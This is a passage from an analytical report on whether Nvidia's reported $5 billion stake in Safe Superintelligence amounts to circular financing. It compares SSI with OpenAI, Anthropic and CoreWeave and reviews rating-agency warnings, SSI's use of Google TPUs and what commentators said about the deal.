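S&P gave a stronger warning on 25 November, two days after Huang's return, saying it was likely to lower Nvidia's AA rating because of greater risks in how the company is run. trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026) reported that S&P expected to cut the rating by only one step unless investigations or new revelations damaged Nvidia's reputation or business. After a one-step cut, Nvidia would still have a very strong rating, and its guarantees would remain useful to lenders.

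Both agencies gave leadership and governance as their main reasons. Moody's concern about financial policies could include Nvidia's spending on customers, but that concern is weak evidence that the agency considers the guarantees dangerous.

Nvidia's share price that autumn is also a poor guide to what investors thought of its customer financing. The company was worth $3.7 trillion on 18 November, compared with about $4.8 trillion at the close on 27 July. AI shares generally fell during those months, but by 18 November Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had also resigned as chief executive. Its shares rose sharply after the board reinstated him, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026). They then fell by more than 7% on the day of S&P's warning. Huang's departure and return clearly had a large effect on the share price, which can't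 be neatly separated from the effect of worries about AI spending.

### What Kress said about further investments

Kress continued Nvidia's investments as interim chief executive, but she said in November that the company would choose carefully which data centres to help finance. Kisner expected her to follow Huang's approach with "a little more conservatism".

Her plans for shareholders might have limited the money available to invest in customers. She called returns to shareholders a "super top priority" and said Nvidia intended to spend the remaining $227.3 billion of its share buyback programme by the end of fiscal 2028. That is about $45 billion a quarter, more than twice the average of the previous three quarters. It would use nearly all of Nvidia's free cash flow if cash flow stayed at the April quarter's level, although the company expects to grow quickly.

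Nvidia can cut buybacks in a downturn, but it will still be bound by its guarantees. If it keeps buying back shares at the current pace, it will also have less cash when customers need help.

Kress went back to being only chief financial officer on 23 November, when Nvidia announced Huang's return. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) mentions no change in investment policy. Huang had said in August that his only regret about the lab investments was not making more of them sooner, so Kress's more cautious remarks may be a poor guide to what Nvidia does next.

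## How the Safe Superintelligence stake differs from the others

Losing its whole $5 billion investment in SSI would barely affect Nvidia's finances. The stake still matters to the argument about circular financing because SSI is an unusual customer that has no income and, until July, did most of its research on Google's chips.

The table compares SSI with three other companies that Nvidia supports. The last column shows how each difference affects the charge that Nvidia is paying for its own sales.

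| | SSI | OpenAI | Anthropic | CoreWeave | Effect on the charge against the SSI deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | Paying users | Paying users | Rent from its customers | Strengthens it |
| Chips | Mostly Google's TPUs until July 2026 | Mostly Nvidia's, with its own chip announced | Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's | Mostly Nvidia's | Weakens it if SSI would otherwise have bought more TPUs |
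| Research | Showed Nvidia unpublished work and will advise on future systems | Cooperates on future hardware | Cooperates on future hardware | Not a lab | Weakens it by an unknown amount |
| Nvidia's support | $5bn reported, no known guarantee | $30bn of shares, guarantees of up to $105bn | $10bn or more of shares | $2bn of shares in 2026, and a promise to rent unsold capacity | Weakens it for Nvidia as a whole, strengthens it for SSI alone |

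### A customer with no income

Kress defends the lab investments mainly by saying that labs have plenty of paying customers and too little compute to serve them. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic. If Nvidia's money helps them get machines sooner, revenue from their users can help pay for the next order. CoreWeave has income too, although some of its customers are labs that spend investors' money.

The defence doesn't fit SSI, which has no users waiting for capacity. Investors have to pay for all of its compute, possibly for years. FutureSearch estimates a 42% chance that SSI will have released nothing, not even a research paper, by the end of 2028. SSI would then need more investment to keep its computers running, and Nvidia might have to choose between investing again and losing SSI as a customer.

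Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's Ohio data centre as a test of whether AI can bring in enough outside revenue to justify spending that the industry itself finances. OpenAI's result could be clear within a few years, but SSI can't be tested this way until it has something to sell.

A purchase isn't circular just because the buyer has no income. Biotech companies spend investors' money on laboratory equipment for years before they have a drug to sell, and few people would call the equipment makers' sales fake. But most of those investors don't sell laboratory equipment. SSI was in a similar position while venture capital firms led its funding, but in July 2026 its only reported new investor was Nvidia, which sells it chips.

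Thinking Machines Lab is the closest comparison among Nvidia's other investments. It has committed to use a gigawatt of Nvidia-powered compute from early 2027, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). It does plan to run products for paying users, but its hardware would cost about eight times what Nvidia reportedly invested in SSI, so it may depend on outside funding even more than SSI does.

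### SSI's use of Google's chips

In April 2025 Google said that SSI was "partnering with Google Cloud to use TPUs", according to TechPowerUp's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. Uses Google TPUs Instead of Regular GPUs* (2025). Two sources told Reuters that SSI was mainly using TPUs. Google had originally kept TPUs for itself but was now trying to sell them to leading labs. Darren Mowry, who manages Google's partnerships with start-ups, told Reuters that among companies building large models "the gravity is increasing dramatically over to us". At the time, Nvidia's GPUs had more than 80% of the AI chip market.

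Google's parent company, Alphabet, also bought shares in SSI that month, so it was both an investor in SSI and its chip supplier more than a year before Nvidia's July deal. If Nvidia's investment is circular, Alphabet's was too, because SSI could have used Alphabet's money to pay Google for TPUs. The size of Alphabet's investment is not public.

SSI apparently still used TPUs in November 2025, when the subtitle of *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) listed it as a buyer. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* that SSI had relied mainly on TPUs until the July deal.

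Reports differ on whether SSI will keep using Google's chips. The Decoder's headline described the deal as "shifting SSI away from Google chips", and 余 (2026) wrote in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia had pulled SSI out of a competitor's hardware system. But StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) reported, without giving a source, that Google Cloud continues to supply TPUs alongside Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia and SSI did not mention Google in their announcement.

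SSI will probably use both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips for a while. Researchers who have worked mainly on TPUs need time to adapt their software to Nvidia's chips, and SSI gave itself a year to complete the expansion. It is not publicly known whether a contract obliges SSI to keep paying Google.

Even if SSI switched entirely from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's chips, replacing its existing TPUs would account for only a small part of its planned compute. For example, if SSI had 10 units of compute in July 2026, all on TPUs, and 100 units a year later, all on Nvidia's chips, only 10 of the 100 would replace existing TPUs. The other 90 would be growth, which Nvidia would have taken from Google only if SSI could have paid Google for a similar expansion.

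That is quite possible, because Alphabet already had a stake in SSI and has plenty of cash. Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April. But it isn't known whether Alphabet was willing to invest more in SSI, or whether venture capital firms would have provided another $5 billion.

### Winning a rival's customer

If SSI would otherwise have spent the same money on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's investment moves sales from Google to Nvidia without changing total spending on AI hardware. Critics who think circular deals exaggerate demand for AI should therefore worry much less about a customer Nvidia wins from Google than about one that nobody else would fund.

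Nvidia's shareholders have reason to care in both cases, because Nvidia would not have made the sales without investing. SSI chose Google's chips before and could return to them when Nvidia's money runs out.

SSI's history also suggests that owning shares in a lab doesn't secure its business. Nvidia reportedly first invested in April 2025, but SSI kept using mainly TPUs for another year. The first stake apparently didn't secure SSI's commitment and loyalty, although StorageNewsletter argued that such stakes do so long before labs have much revenue. The July investment may work better because it is probably larger and comes with access to Nvidia's newest systems.

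Like Nvidia, Google can offer a lab billions of dollars along with its hardware, and AMD has promised Anthropic up to $5 billion, so Nvidia isn't the only supplier that competes this way. A small chip company can't match such offers, so it could fairly object to investments like Nvidia's in SSI. The objection would be stronger if Nvidia had required SSI to give up TPUs, but neither company has disclosed such a condition.

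In 2024 the Department of Justice was examining whether Nvidia charged higher prices to customers who also bought AI chips from rivals such as AMD, according to VCPost's *Nvidia Finally Faces DOJ Antitrust Investigation After Push From Senator Warren* (2024). If Nvidia gave cheap capital only to customers who avoid rival chips, the effect could be much the same as charging the others more.

US senators have also questioned Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that designs rival AI chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive without buying the company outright. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice not to let large technology companies use such deals to avoid merger reviews. In March, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Huang that the Groq deal "could stifle competition" (Senator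 Warren's office, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to*, 2026).

The senators' concern doesn't easily apply to SSI. Groq could have taken sales from Nvidia, while SSI buys chips rather than selling them. Nvidia also left SSI's founders in charge of their company. A competition case about the SSI stake would have to be based on harm to Google or other chip suppliers.

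### Research as a return on the investment

Nvidia examined SSI's unpublished research before investing, and the two companies plan to use SSI's insights in designing Nvidia's future systems. Those insights could benefit Nvidia even if SSI bought very few chips.

Nvidia would recover its whole investment if the insights helped it win about $6.7 billion of extra business from other companies, only about 1.6% of the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027. The return would still come from chip sales, but mostly to buyers spending their own money.

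OpenAI and Anthropic offer Nvidia similar advice and have far more experience running large systems for millions of users. SSI's advice may still be worth having because its research is different. According to The Decoder, Sutskever said it focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". If future models need a different kind of computation, Nvidia would want to know several years before its customers ask for it.

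SSI's research could also reduce demand for chips. Globes wrote that if SSI's rumoured model can keep learning, models could become more efficient and scale could become less of an advantage, so the largest AI companies might need fewer processors. Nvidia would then benefit from an early warning, and its SSI shares would make up for some of the lost sales.

OpenAI's valuation gives an idea of how much of a fall in chip sales the SSI shares could make up for. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If Nvidia invested in SSI at the old $32 billion valuation and SSI became worth as much as OpenAI, the $5 billion stake would be worth about $169 billion. If Nvidia invested at $100 billion, the stake would be worth about $60 billion. Both figures ignore shares that SSI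 would sell to later investors. Even the larger amount is only 40% of the revenue Nvidia expects this year, so the shares could not make up for a lasting fall in chip sales.

The same figures show why an ordinary investor might have wanted the shares. A 3% chance of SSI matching OpenAI would justify the $32 billion valuation, ignoring later share sales and the years of waiting. A $100 billion valuation would require a chance of about 8%. FutureSearch's central forecast, however, is that SSI's reported valuation will still be $32 billion at the end of 2027.

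Outsiders have almost no evidence for judging SSI's research. Globes reported that a senior researcher in Toronto had posted about trying an impressive model from an anonymous company, but the post didn't name SSI, so it is very weak evidence. The news site Semafor recommended scepticism because AI breakthroughs don't usually happen in secret.

The best evidence of SSI's progress is that Nvidia looked at its research and then invested. Axios called the deal "something of a public validation" for SSI, and 余 thought Nvidia seemed to have confirmed important progress. But a venture fund's investment would be stronger evidence, because the fund would make money only if its SSI shares did well. Nvidia can also profit from selling SSI hardware, so it could sensibly invest in research it considered merely promising. It also had little time to check the research, since the companies agreed the deal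 within weeks.

SSI's research therefore gives Nvidia a plausible reason to invest that is unrelated to supporting its own sales. The strength of that reason depends on work that only SSI, Nvidia and perhaps a few other investors have seen.

### A small stake, but a large part of SSI's money

The reported $5 billion is a sixth of Nvidia's planned $30 billion investment in OpenAI and less than 5% of the maximum guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site. Even if SSI spent all of it on Nvidia's hardware within a year, the sales would equal about 1.2% of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027, too little to explain much of Nvidia's growth.

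Neither company has disclosed a guarantee for SSI. If SSI fails, Nvidia could therefore lose the money it invests, whatever it paid for its earlier shares, and SSI's future orders, but it has no known duty to pay SSI's rent. With OpenAI and CoreWeave, Nvidia has promised to make payments if demand falls short or the customer fails.

There is no evidence that SSI has received a guarantee from Nvidia, but an undisclosed one is possible. Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio grew by about $9.5 billion in the quarter that included the SSI deal, and it has not named everyone they cover. A cloud company might also ask for a guarantee before building a large site for a tenant with no income.

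Nvidia may also be able to stop before paying the full $5 billion. 陈 (2026), in *50亿美元砸向AI初创企业*, noted that large commitments to start-ups usually depend on milestones. The terms of the SSI investment, however, are still secret.

The stake is small for Nvidia but very large for SSI. In January, Huang defended the CoreWeave investment as "a small percentage" of the money CoreWeave would have to raise. He called the idea that it was circular "ridiculous", Bloomberg (2026) reported. His argument works quite well for CoreWeave, where Nvidia's $2 billion would cover about 1% of the company's planned hardware. It also works for the shares Nvidia bought at Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, which added about 8% to Anthropic's cash. It works less well for Nvidia's first agreement with Anthropic, in November 2025, when Anthropic had less money.

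Nvidia's $5 billion makes up more than 60% of the roughly $8 billion in SSI's reported funding rounds. For now, SSI's expansion therefore depends on its chip supplier's money more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's does. Nvidia's share will fall if SSI raises much more from other investors.

### What commentators said about the deal

Much of the discussion of circular financing on 27 July was about OpenAI. Axios described Nvidia's possible guarantee in Ohio as "circular" and covered SSI as separate news later in the same article. Neither The Decoder's report on SSI nor CTech's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* raised the issue. It would be wrong to count the coverage about OpenAI as criticism of the SSI deal.

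陈 called the SSI investment the latest in a series of circular financing deals between chip makers and AI developers. 陈 also mentioned AMD's promise to Anthropic a week earlier, and critics' complaint that such deals blur the line between supplier and customer.

Dina stressed that SSI had "no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon". It therefore had no money coming in from customers, which fits the charge of circular financing. SSI's spending fits the charge less well, because SSI had been using mostly Google's chips and has no published obligation to spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's hardware.

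StorageNewsletter wrote that deals like this looked less like venture investments than "compute-supply agreements wrapped in strategic equity". But it also asked whether the pattern was a virtuous circle, in which compute attracts investors, whose money buys more compute, which makes the lab more valuable. For SSI, the last step depends entirely on what investors believe about its research. StorageNewsletter expected SSI's expansion to contribute to a new wave of multi-gigawatt sites, but Nvidia's $5 billion would buy at most about an eighth of a gigawatt of Vera Rubin hardware.

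余 argued that the investment made sense because it gave Nvidia an ideal test case for its next chips and a link to a new line of research. 余 also guessed that Huang might be acting out of concern for safety and openness, because Nvidia announced an alliance to share open-source AI safety tools on the same day. The timing is weak evidence, and Safe Superintelligence publishes nothing, which makes it an odd choice for someone who wants openness.

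Semafor defended the investment most directly. It wrote that the deal could be viewed as Nvidia "paying for a customer" and expected much of the money to return through GPU purchases, but it considered the bet fairly safe because someone else would want SSI's computer if SSI failed. It noted that Meta and SpaceX's AI business had already rented out spare capacity at their own sites.

Finding new users would be easier for SSI's computer than for the Ohio site, which would be about 34 times as large as anything SSI could buy with $5 billion. But new users might not prevent a loss for Nvidia. If SSI owned the machines, it could rent them out or sell them, and its shareholders might recover something. If SSI rented the machines from a cloud company, that company would keep them, and Nvidia's stake in SSI could be worth nothing. Semafor's argument is also about whether Nvidia will lose money,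 but Semafor largely agreed with the critics that Nvidia is funding its own sales.
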